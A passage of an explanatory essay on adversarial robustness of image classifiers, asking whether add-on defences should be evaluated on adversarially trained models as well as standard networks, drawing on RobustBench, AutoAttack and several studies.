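# Should adversarial defences be tested on robust models as well as standard ones?

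## What standard and robust models are, and what is being asked

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system err. Researchers have studied the problem most in image classification, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice but still make the classifier label a cat as a truck. Some defences change how the classifier learns. Others keep the trained classifier as it is and add a separate component, such as a filter that cleans each picture or a detector that rejects suspicious ones.

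Many people who propose an add-on defence of this sort test it on a standard network, meaning one trained on ordinary data with no measure against adversarial alterations. Robust models, whose training did include such a measure, are free to download, however. Anyone hoping to combine an add-on with a robust model would want to know whether a good result on a standard network carries over. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, with some from vision-language models, which process pictures and text together.

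### Adversarial examples and threat models

A toy example shows how small changes add up. An image has four grey pixels with brightness 120, 64, 200 and 31 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A classifier adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers "cat" if the total exceeds 200. The total is 225, so it answers "cat". An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels darkens the first and third by 8 and brightens the other two by 8. The total becomes 112 − 72 + 192 − 39 = 193, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Each pixel changed by only about 3% of the scale, but every change lowered the total. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

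An attacker can change far more numbers in a real image. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A picture in ImageNet, a larger test set with a thousand classes, has about 150,000 numbers at the usual resolution.

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless it specifies the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for a threat model, which states the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The adversary's goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Its capability is usually defined by a limit on how far the altered input may be from the original. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured using a norm, which is a rule for calculating the size of a change.

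Two norms recur in this literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so in the toy case the perturbation has size 8. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, which gives 16 for the same perturbation. The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker may make. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far over the limit. The ℓ2 budget, in turn, lets an attacker move one colour value by half the scale if nothing else changes, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out. A claim of robustness therefore applies to a particular norm and ε, and a model that resists one set of changes may fail on another.

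Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker need not keep changes small in any norm. They defend using these budgets because they are well defined, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. However, resisting small bounded changes does not show that a model would resist those attackers.

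The usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge is the harshest one, the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model, its parameters and how any defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle in security engineering, which holds that a system should stay safe even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. An adaptive attack exploits this full knowledge of a defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use.

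### How adversarial training makes a robust model

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters until its average error on the training pictures is small. Adversarial training has the same aim but computes the error on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this as a min-max problem. With ε for the budget, where they use γ, it reads:

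min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training picture and y for its correct label. E is the average over the pairs (x, y) in the data. The perturbation δ is an array of changes with one entry per pixel value, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε keeps its size within the budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The inner "max" finds the perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss, and the outer "min" adjusts the parameters to make that loss small. When ε is zero, the formula becomes ordinary training.

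Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss, moves every value a step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. It repeats this a few times, and the training procedure then updates the network on the result. Because the update changes the network, the next round needs new perturbations. Each PGD step requires roughly one more forward and backward pass through the network, so training with three steps takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training.

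The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) are typical adversarially trained models. They were trained on ImageNet using three PGD steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and evaluated with a 100-step PGD attack and a stronger package of attacks. The test should be harder than the training because a network can learn to withstand a short, weak attack and still fail against a longer one.

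Variants of adversarial training differ mainly in the loss. TRADES, for example, adds a term that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed pictures. Zhang and colleagues compare six such methods and find that in most cases adversarial training also improved resistance to random perturbations, which it does not directly target.

### Measuring robust accuracy

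Papers generally report robust accuracy, R(m), which is the share of test pictures that a model m classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no perturbation.

Computing R(m) exactly would mean ruling out every allowed perturbation, which is intractable in general (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Researchers therefore run attacks and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. A failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe, since a better one might have succeeded. Every robust accuracy measured this way is thus an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a weak model look strong. The best-known cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, in which the defence spoils the gradient that attacks like PGD follow, so the search fails even though the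 harmful perturbations still exist.

AutoAttack, the standard remedy, combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual classification loss and one with a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the gradient is misleading. The attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

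Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on this procedure, with a collection of downloadable robust models. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each model at fixed budgets, which in ℓ∞ are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also lists that lower accuracy and ranks the model by it.

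Croce and colleagues exclude from their benchmark classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation for each input at prediction time, because these features often hinder the standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool. An add-on filter that injects random noise or solves a small optimisation problem for each picture is therefore excluded, and its reported robustness depends on which attacks its designers thought to try.

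The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, a very large convolutional network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. The leaderboard also includes a standard network, a smaller WideResNet-28-10, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, meaning that an adversary with full access can make it misclassify every image. A robust model with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy.

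ImageNet is harder. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ list have a mean clean accuracy of 73.12% and a mean robust accuracy of 46.69%. The ten most robust average 77.94% on clean pictures. The highest clean accuracy among the 30 works out at 81.48%, against 91.00% for the best standard model. That comparison is a bit unfair to robust training, because the architectures differ. When Bunzel matched each robust model to a standard network of the same or the closest available architecture, the robust models were on average 8.52 points less accurate on clean pictures. This gap is one reason people still deploy standard networks, and why an add-on that protected them with little extra computation would be useful.

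Four models at the lower end of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard score between 0.00% and 1.35% under AutoAttack, although their designers presented them as robust. A model counts as robust when strong attacks have failed against it on a good share of inputs, whatever its training was meant to achieve.

AutoAttack also has limits. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that a single ε hides how fast a model's accuracy falls as the budget grows, and that rankings change with ε. All ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. They also found that, on 13 held-out models under ℓ∞, AutoAttack achieved between 98.3% and 99.7% of the best result that any attack in their pool could find. So for a plain adversarially trained model, the AutoAttack figure is probably close to its true robustness, or at least to what current attacks can reveal. This result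 doesn't cover models with an add-on that AutoAttack wasn't designed to attack.

### What a defence can change

Defences differ in what they alter, and the difference decides whether one can combine them.

Some defences change how a model is trained. The main example is adversarial training, which produces a new set of parameters. Applying it to a standard network turns that network into a robust model, so it makes little sense to ask whether adversarial training "works on" a robust model.

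Other defences alter the input. A purifier is meant to remove the perturbation before the classifier processes the image, for example by adding noise and then using a generative model to restore a clean-looking image. The classifier is unchanged, so a purifier can in principle be placed in front of any model.

Another group of defences alters the model at prediction time instead of retraining it. Like purifiers, these are test-time defences. MeanSparse, which appears several times on RobustBench, inserts an extra operator into a network after adversarial training. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a standard network and a robust one to recover clean accuracy without giving up much robustness. Its listed figures are 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

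Finally, detectors look for traces of an attack and refuse inputs that show them. Robust accuracy does not quite fit detectors, because a refusal is neither a correct label nor a successful attack. Evaluations more often report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate on clean pictures, and any comparison between base models has to use the same rate.

The term "robustness-aware defence" cuts across these groups and has no settled definition. It could cover any defence against adversarial examples, only defences whose own components went through adversarial training, or defences designed for use on robust models. Here it means a protective method designed with the model's behaviour under adversarial perturbation in mind. A detector that flags pictures whose label changes under slight noise qualifies, because its design assumes something about how models respond to perturbed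 inputs. The definition concerns only design, so a defence that meets it may still fail, and its designers may have considered only standard networks.

### Robustness gain and the three comparisons

Call the classifier to which someone adds a defence the base model. The defence's robustness gain on a base model m is

G(m) = R(m with defence) − R(m)

where both terms use the same test pictures, norm and ε, and each comes from the strongest attack anyone has found against that particular system. The last condition does a lot of work. RobustBench lists MeanSparse on top of its leading CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 1.57 points, which an attack adapted to the added operator turned into a loss of 0.61.

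R is an upper bound, so G is a difference between two upper bounds, and its possible error depends on whether the base model is standard or robust. A standard network's measured robust accuracy of 0.0% cannot be an overestimate, so any error lies in the defended term, and the measured gain is the most the defence can have achieved on those pictures. On a robust model both terms may be too high, so the measured gain may be too high or too low, and a difference of about a point may be only measurement error.

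Papers make three different comparisons when they say that a defence "improves robustness". Suppose a defence raises the robust accuracy of the standard WideResNet-28-10 from 0.0% to 40%, and the alternative is the robust WideResNet-28-10, at 67.73%. The 40% is invented, and the other two figures are from RobustBench.

| Systems compared | What the difference measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
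| Standard network with the defence, and the same network without it | The gain on a standard network | 40 − 0 = 40 points |
| Robust model with the defence, and the same robust model without it | The gain on a robust model | Unknown until someone runs it |
| Standard network with the defence, and a robust model without it | Which of the two resists attack better | 40 − 67.73 = −27.73 points |

In this example the defence greatly improves the standard network, but anyone who wanted robustness would still do better to download the robust model and use it without the defence. We still don't know from this whether adding the defence would lift the robust model above 67.73%.

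The rows also take different amounts of work to fill in. Once researchers have measured the defended standard network, they can fill in the bottom row by subtracting a published figure, provided the budgets and attacks match. For the middle row, they need a new experiment that tests the defence on a robust model, using an attack designed for the combination.

The word "vanilla" adds to the confusion because papers use it differently. Bunzel uses it for a model without adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a plug-in for a network's internal signals, reports an improvement of 4.99 points over the "vanilla backbone" for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That backbone had been adversarially trained and was "vanilla" only in lacking the plug-in. The 4.99 points are therefore a gain on a robust model, but a reader who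 took the word in Bunzel's sense would count them as a gain on a standard one.

The question is whether a defence's gain on a standard network predicts its gain on a robust model. The two gains can hardly be the same size, if only because a robust model that already withstands two thirds of attacks leaves less room for improvement. But gains on standard networks might still predict whether a defence helps a robust model at all, or which of two defences helps it more. If they predict either, researchers can screen ideas on standard networks and trust the outcome. If they predict neither, a claim that a defence strengthens robust models has to be tested on robust models.

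## The case for testing on robust models

The argument for testing defences on robust models has three premises. First, a standard network loses almost all its accuracy under attack, so it is easy to improve. Second, a method presented as progress has to improve the best model already available. Third, users who care about attacks will start from a robust model anyway, so they need to know how a defence affects it. The first premise is largely arithmetic, the second depends on what researchers claim for a defence, and the third depends on who will use it.

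### Headroom and the floor effect

A base model's headroom is the distance between its clean accuracy, C(m), and its robust accuracy:

H(m) = C(m) − R(m)

*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models on clean pictures and under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The standard model classifies 94.8% of clean pictures correctly and none under attack, so its headroom, the gap between the two accuracies, is 94.8 points. A robust model called Rebuffi scores 92.2% and 66.6%, which leaves 25.6 points. The other four models, all robust, have between 22.6 and 37.8 points. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has only 20.0.

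Headroom is roughly the most that a defence can add. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget also allows the attacker to change nothing at all. This remains true with a defence in place, so the robustness gain G(m) has a ceiling:

G(m) ≤ H(m) + [C(m with defence) − C(m)]

The bracket is the defence's effect on clean accuracy. If the defence leaves clean accuracy alone, the ceiling is the headroom.

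The gain also has a lower limit, G(m) ≥ −R(m), because robust accuracy cannot fall below zero. If clean accuracy stays the same, the gain must lie between 0 and 94.8 points on the standard network and between −66.6 and 25.6 on Rebuffi. A harmful defence can therefore lower robust accuracy on Rebuffi but not on the standard network, which statisticians call a floor effect.

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, because the ten classes are equally common, and no attack could change its answer. Replacing the standard network with this classifier would raise robust accuracy by 10 points, while replacing the Rebuffi model with it would lower robust accuracy by 56.6 points.

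Something close to this happened in Ghamizi and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned the standard network, meaning they continued its training for a while, on pictures chosen in a particular way. It ended up with 9.2% clean accuracy, about what guessing would give, and 9.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. (Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same pictures, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off.) By the definition of robustness gain, the ruined network had improved by 9.8 points.

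Dividing each gain by the headroom might put the two kinds of base model on the same scale. A defence that recovered a quarter of the headroom would gain 23.7 points on the standard network and 6.4 on Rebuffi, and the two results would count as equal. This corrects for the ceiling but not for the floor, since a harmful defence still scores zero on the standard network.

The pictures left for a defence to protect also differ between standard and robust models. Suppose a filter in front of a standard network protects 400 of 1,000 test pictures. The Rebuffi model already withstands attack on about 666 of the 1,000, and the filter's 400 could all be among those. The filter would then add nothing to Rebuffi, which would still get 256 pictures wrong under attack that it classifies correctly when clean. Adversarial training failed to protect those 256, and testing on a standard network can't show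 whether a defence would protect them.

### Adding to the best available model

The easier robust models are to obtain, the more the second premise matters. Bunzel counted 98 on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget, published between 2018 and 2024, and another 38 for CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the task. RobustBench's software loads one with a single function call, so researchers can test a defence on a robust model without doing adversarial training themselves.

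Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have had the same argument about baselines. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, asked whether an improvement over a weak baseline still holds on a strong one. They examined 109 papers that reported results on a test collection from a 2004 competition. In 36 of the papers, the baseline was worse than the competition's median entry, and only six of the 109 reported a score above the competition's best.

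They then added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned older method whose average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, was 0.3033. Only one, DRMM, improved on it significantly, reaching 0.3152. The other four scored between 0.2995 and 0.3051. The paper that introduced DRMM had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 on a weaker baseline, so the gain on the strong baseline was about half as large. This comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

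Yang and colleagues explain that gains may not add up when two methods exploit the same signal. The equivalent for defences is the filter that protects only pictures Rebuffi already handles. But they also mention a study of search-result diversification in which gains did add up after better tuning. Their result is a reason to test a defence on a strong baseline, but not to assume in advance that it will fail. Search ranking also involves no attacker, so the rate of one in five is no evidence about defences.

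A robust base model can still be a weak baseline. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. They note that this could outweigh the improvement from a newly proposed method. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that virtually all the gains of newer algorithms over plain adversarial training with PGD could also be achieved by stopping the plain version earlier. For an ℓ2 model on CIFAR-10, stopping early reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. A defence that improves a badly trained robust model may therefore only be making up for the bad training.

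Some recent work does test on robust models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports results for its plug-in on two architectures, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10, under three kinds of adversarial training, which avoids the floor effect. But both networks are much smaller than the WideResNet-94-16 at the top of the leaderboard, so we can't tell from these results whether the plug-in would improve the best available model. Testing the leading models is feasible if researchers find ways to use less computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* covers four models from the leaderboard, including the first-ranked one, and attacks only a quarter of the test images to save computation.

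The premise applies only to claims of progress in robustness. A defence might be useful because it needs little compute or preserves clean accuracy, and a paper that claims only these benefits need not beat the top models on the leaderboard.

### What users start from

Someone willing to run extra software on every picture presumably cares about resisting attacks, and could start by downloading a robust model. A defence's gain on a standard network is then irrelevant to them, and choosing a defence by that gain could leave their model less robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-evaluated nine defences and found that four weakened a base model that was already robust.

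The third premise is a guess about what people deploy, and Ghamizi and colleagues give no data on this. Robust models are less accurate on clean inputs, by an average of 8.52 points in Bunzel's matched comparison on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues accept that any drop in clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and an error on an attacked input does little harm. A user in that position will keep the standard network, and so needs to know how much a defence improves it. The premise therefore holds for users who are willing to give up some clean accuracy, and it's unclear how many there are.

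### How many papers use only standard networks

Ghamizi and colleagues surveyed software-engineering research, where "testing" a network means finding or generating inputs that expose its errors. Researchers often then retrain the network on those inputs to repair it. Ghamizi and colleagues selected 30 papers from highly ranked software-engineering venues out of an initial 86 published from 2018 to 2022. They checked each for ten weaknesses in experimental design, including a lack of robust models.

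By one count, none of 30 papers evaluated robustness improvements on a state-of-the-art robust model. Twenty-two used only non-robust models, two used models with basic or weak protection, and the other six came out before robust models were publicly available.

The figure of 22 needs care, because most of the 30 papers did not try to make a network more robust. According to the same survey, 21 improved no property of the network, and most of these only generated test inputs and judged them by how much of the network they exercised. Of the other nine, four (according to the survey's text) or five (according to its table) aimed at robustness. So at least 17 of the 22 had no improvement in robustness to check.

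The survey also excludes papers inconsistently. It leaves out 21 papers as not concerned with robustness when counting how many compared their method with adversarial training, but leaves out only the six early ones when counting how many used robust models. If it had excluded the same 21 papers from both counts, the 22 would have shrunk to a handful.

Testing on a robust model might still have improved a paper that only generates test inputs, since errors are easier to provoke in a standard network, which makes the method's success rate look better. But the survey doesn't show how often people who propose adversarial defences test them only on standard networks, because it covers one neighbouring field and most of its papers were written for other purposes.

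Two of its other counts bear more directly on the quality of the evidence. Nine papers fine-tuned a network on new test inputs, and seven of those did not check whether the extra training alone could explain the improvement. None of the papers that should have compared their method with adversarial training did so.

### Where the rule comes from

Ghamizi and colleagues say that robustness should be studied on models that are already robust, and cite the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues as support. The 18 February 2019 version of those guidelines contains no such rule.

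Carlini and colleagues come close to recommending tests on robust models in several passages. They ask researchers who combine defences to argue why the combination is useful, which would apply to a defence added to an adversarially trained network. They ask for comparisons with earlier defences to use the accuracy that remained under the strongest later attack, even if the original paper claimed more. They also recommend computing attacks on a strong adversarially trained model and then trying them on the defended system. That last test uses the robust model to produce attacks and doesn't require adding the defence to it.

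They even recommend attacking an undefended model, made by removing the protective components from a defended system. If the attack fails there too, it is probably faulty. This test checks the attack and doesn't estimate what the defence would add to a robust model, so it doesn't contradict the rule, but it does give researchers a reason to keep an undefended network in the experiment.

The authority of the guidelines therefore can't justify the rule. Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that attacks succeed more often on non-robust models, so a method can improve those models more. This headroom argument holds without the citation to the guidelines.

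### Scores that change sign between models

The experiments in the same paper compare one standard network with five robust models, all from RobustBench. The standard network is a WideResNet-28-10, as are two of the robust models, Carmon and Gowal28. Rebuffi and Gowal70 are much larger WideResNet-70-16s, and Engstrom is a ResNet-50. Engstrom was trained adversarially with common data augmentation, simple alterations that add variety to the training pictures. Training for the other four added unlabelled data or more elaborate augmentation. The evaluation used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with and without attack.

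Ghamizi and colleagues first examined the scores that software engineers use to choose test pictures likely to reveal errors. Neuron coverage counts how many of the network's units a set of pictures activates. Two "surprise" scores, LSA and DSA, measure how unusual a picture's internal activations are compared with those of the training data. DeepGini uses the network's class probabilities, and the first-order loss (FoL) uses the loss around a perturbed picture.

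To see whether a score finds errors, they split the test pictures into 40 random groups of 25 and compared each group's score with the model's accuracy on that group. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A useful score should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy, meaning that groups with higher scores tend to contain more errors.

On the standard network's clean pictures, LSA and DSA looked equally good, with correlations of −0.768 and −0.787. On the clean pictures of the two robust models with the same architecture, DSA's correlations were stronger, at −0.878 on Carmon and −0.928 on Gowal28, while LSA's were close to zero, at −0.093 and −0.110. A researcher who had tried both scores only on the standard network would have had no reason to prefer DSA.

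Under AutoAttack, DSA's correlations stayed between −0.936 and −0.959 on all five robust models. LSA's changed sign:

| Robust model | Architecture | LSA and accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | ResNet-50 | 0.906 |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.184 |
| Gowal28 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.277 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | −0.963 |
| Gowal70 | WideResNet-70-16 | −0.878 |

The sign is negative on the two largest networks and positive on the other three, so architecture might explain the sign as well as training does. Five models are too few to separate the two explanations. LSA is also sensitive to its settings. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the number of features it uses from 100 to 300, its correlation on Rebuffi's clean pictures went from 0.914 to −0.838. Part of the disagreement between models therefore comes from instability in the score and would exist even without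 adversarial training.

Under AutoAttack, the standard network's accuracy is 0% in all 40 groups. This is the floor effect again, and it leaves no correlation to report, because the groups all tie and can't be ranked for comparison with the score. A much smaller perturbation budget might raise the network's accuracy above 0%, but the experiment would then concern a weaker attacker.

### Fine-tuning the same six models

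The second experiment comes closer to testing a defence. Ghamizi and colleagues fine-tuned each of the six models for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, with PGD perturbations of up to 8/255. They used the full original training set in the plain version. In the guided versions, they replaced half of it with a smaller number of pictures selected using one of the scores. The entries are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

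| Base model | Before | Plain | Neuron coverage | LSA | DeepGini | FoL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 36.6 | 23.8 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| Engstrom | 49.3 | 54.2 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Carmon | 59.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Rebuffi | 66.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 44.0 | 48.8 |
| Gowal70 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 5.1 |
| Gowal28 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

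Fine-tuning guided by neuron coverage raised the standard network's robust accuracy from 0 to 23.8%, but lowered Rebuffi's from 66.6% to 50.6% and that of the other four robust models by 2.1 to 9.1 points. Someone who tested only the standard network could have reported a 23.8-point gain without finding that the procedure made all five robust models worse.

However, the plain version also lowered Rebuffi, to 54.5%, so 12.1 of the 16 lost points came without any guidance from neuron coverage. On the standard network, the plain version did better than the guided one by 12.8 points, and it beat the neuron-coverage version on all six models.

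Testing on the standard network would therefore have led to the right conclusion about neuron coverage if the researcher had also run plain adversarial fine-tuning for comparison. Omitting that comparison did more damage than the choice of base model. The remaining argument for robust models is that they revealed the problem without it. On each of the five, a simple before-and-after measurement showed a loss. On the standard network, the same measurement showed a large gain, because adversarial training of almost any quality improves on zero robustness. This is a practical advantage, since no paper in the survey that should have included a comparison with adversarial training did so.

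Even the comparison with the plain version is imperfect. The guided versions replaced half the training set with a smaller selection, and Ghamizi and colleagues did not test a version with the same number of pictures chosen at random. Some of the shortfall may come from training on fewer original pictures, regardless of the score used to select them.

It is not clear why plain adversarial fine-tuning harmed Rebuffi. One possible cause is robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training reduces robust accuracy on new pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this on a ResNet-18, whose robust test accuracy jumped when the learning rate first dropped, after 100 epochs, and then fell as training continued. Another is that the fine-tuning lacked the extra data and techniques used in Rebuffi's original training. Engstrom, the only robust model to gain from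 plain adversarial fine-tuning, had the simplest training of the five, which fits this explanation. Ghamizi and colleagues tested neither explanation.

### Where robust models also mislead

Tests on robust models still need a strong attack. Plain adversarial fine-tuning improved all five robust models by 2.5 to 9.4 points when measured with PGD, but harmed four of them when measured with AutoAttack. The Rebuffi model gained 4.7 points under PGD and lost 12.1 under AutoAttack. The fine-tuning had used PGD, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the same attack as in training is likely to overestimate robustness.

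The fine-tuned standard network shows another of their warning signs. It scored 85.0% under PGD but only 68.9% under FGSM, a single-step attack. PGD takes many steps and should do at least as much damage, so the 85.0% figure can't be right. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 36.6%.

Using the same pictures for repair and evaluation, a form of data leakage, inflated the results more on robust models than on the standard one. When fine-tuning was guided by neuron coverage, leakage raised the standard network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.8% to 27.3%. Carmon's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 62.7%, which made a loss from its original 59.5% look like a gain. Gowal28's rose from 57.0% to 87.4%.

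Results on the two Gowal models also contradict Ghamizi and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training "always" gave the best robustness after repair. On Gowal28, guidance by LSA reached 63.9%, above both the plain version and the original model. On Gowal70, DeepGini reached 66.2%, again above both. The gains over the original models are tiny, about five pictures in a thousand for Gowal28 and one in a thousand for Gowal70. Ghamizi and colleagues ran their experiments five times but report only that the standard deviation was less than 1%, which can't rule out chance for gains this small. The sensible reading is that these two procedures did no measurable harm. Gowal70 also gained 1.9 points from fine-tuning on unperturbed pictures, and Ghamizi and colleagues don't explain why, though the same fine-tuning cut Carmon from 59.5% to 6.6% and Rebuffi from 66.6% to 19.7%.

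Results on a standard network might still help a researcher choose between methods, even if the size of the gain means little. On the standard network the four scores ranked, from best to worst, neuron coverage, DeepGini, FoL and LSA. Neuron coverage also came first on Rebuffi and, narrowly, on Engstrom, but on Gowal28 the order was reversed. Four scores and five robust models provide little evidence either way, and even the top-ranked score usually left the robust model worse than before.

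Testing on one robust model would not have been enough, because the effect of plain adversarial fine-tuning depended on the model. Fine-tuning raised Engstrom's score by 4.9 points and lowered Rebuffi's by 12.1.

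## The case for testing on standard networks

A company that already runs a standard network wants to know what a defence would do for that network, and it can't learn this from a result on the robust Rebuffi model. If most users are in this position, a standard network is the realistic test model. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, give reasons to think that they are. They expect attacks on commercial systems to be rare, like fraud among card transactions, so firms will hesitate to adopt a protection that makes the system less accurate when it isn't under attack. Firms also retrain and adjust their models often, and would have to repeat the robust training each time. Vaishnavi and colleagues base this argument on firms' incentives, and don't count how many deployed models are robust.

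Testing on standard networks also makes a defence's effect easier to measure. A standard network gets almost nothing right under attack, so any accuracy it keeps when defended must come from the defence.

### The price of a robust model

In Vaishnavi and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with seven PGD steps took about seven times as long as ordinary training. Anyone who changes the architecture has to repeat the training. Downloading a robust model avoids this only if someone has published one for the task. The models on RobustBench recognise the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so a hospital that sorts X-rays would have to train its own.

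Vaishnavi and colleagues propose a faster way to get a robust network, which is to train it on ordinary pictures while making its internal representation more like that of an existing robust model. On a reduced version of ImageNet, they started from a robust AlexNet, an older architecture, and trained a ResNet-50 about 18 times faster than adversarial training would have. The new network was about 6% less accurate on ordinary pictures and about 12% less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one.

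On CIFAR-10, robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, list robust WideResNet-28-10 models from 2020 with clean accuracies between 85.36% and 89.48%. The robust WideResNet-28-10 described earlier reaches 92.16%, and the standard one 94.78%. The gap was 5.3 to 9.4 points and is now 2.6, though some of the improvement came from training on synthetic images, which takes more computation. On ImageNet, the average gap in Bunzel's matched comparison was still 8.52 points in 2026.

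Whether a gap of this size matters depends on how often attacks occur. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and count all errors equally. The standard WideResNet-28-10 fails on every attacked input, so its overall accuracy is 94.78(1 − p) per cent. The robust model's is 92.16(1 − p) + 67.73p. The two are equal when

2.62(1 − p) = 67.73p

which gives p ≈ 3.7%. If attackers alter fewer than about one input in 27, the standard network makes fewer errors. With Bunzel's averages for ImageNet, the break-even point is about 15%. An error that an attacker causes on purpose may do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would lower both thresholds.

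Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Nie and colleagues collect results for three ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each trained against a different kind of perturbation and attacked with all three. One of the attacks, StAdv, slightly shifts parts of the image instead of changing the pixel values directly. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

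| Trained against | ℓ∞ attack (8/255) | ℓ2 attack (1.0) | StAdv attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| ℓ2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

The classifier trained against StAdv is hardly better than a standard network under the two norm-bounded attacks. Some training methods aim for broader protection, but that protection is somewhat weaker. In the same comparison, a classifier trained with one of these methods has accuracies of 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% under the three attacks.

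### Cleaning the picture before classification

Diffusion purification is the best-known add-on for people who want protection without retraining. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. DiffPure, the version that Nie and colleagues introduced, starts by adding noise to the incoming picture x, which an attacker may have altered:

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

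Here z is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution, and t\* sets the amount of noise. As t\* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, so less of the picture remains. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule of up to 1,000 noise steps, and α is about 0.90 after 100 steps. At that point, the picture's values have shrunk to 95% of their size, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is roughly five times as large.

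The diffusion model then estimates the noise in the picture, removes a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and repeats until the picture looks clean. The classifier labels it.

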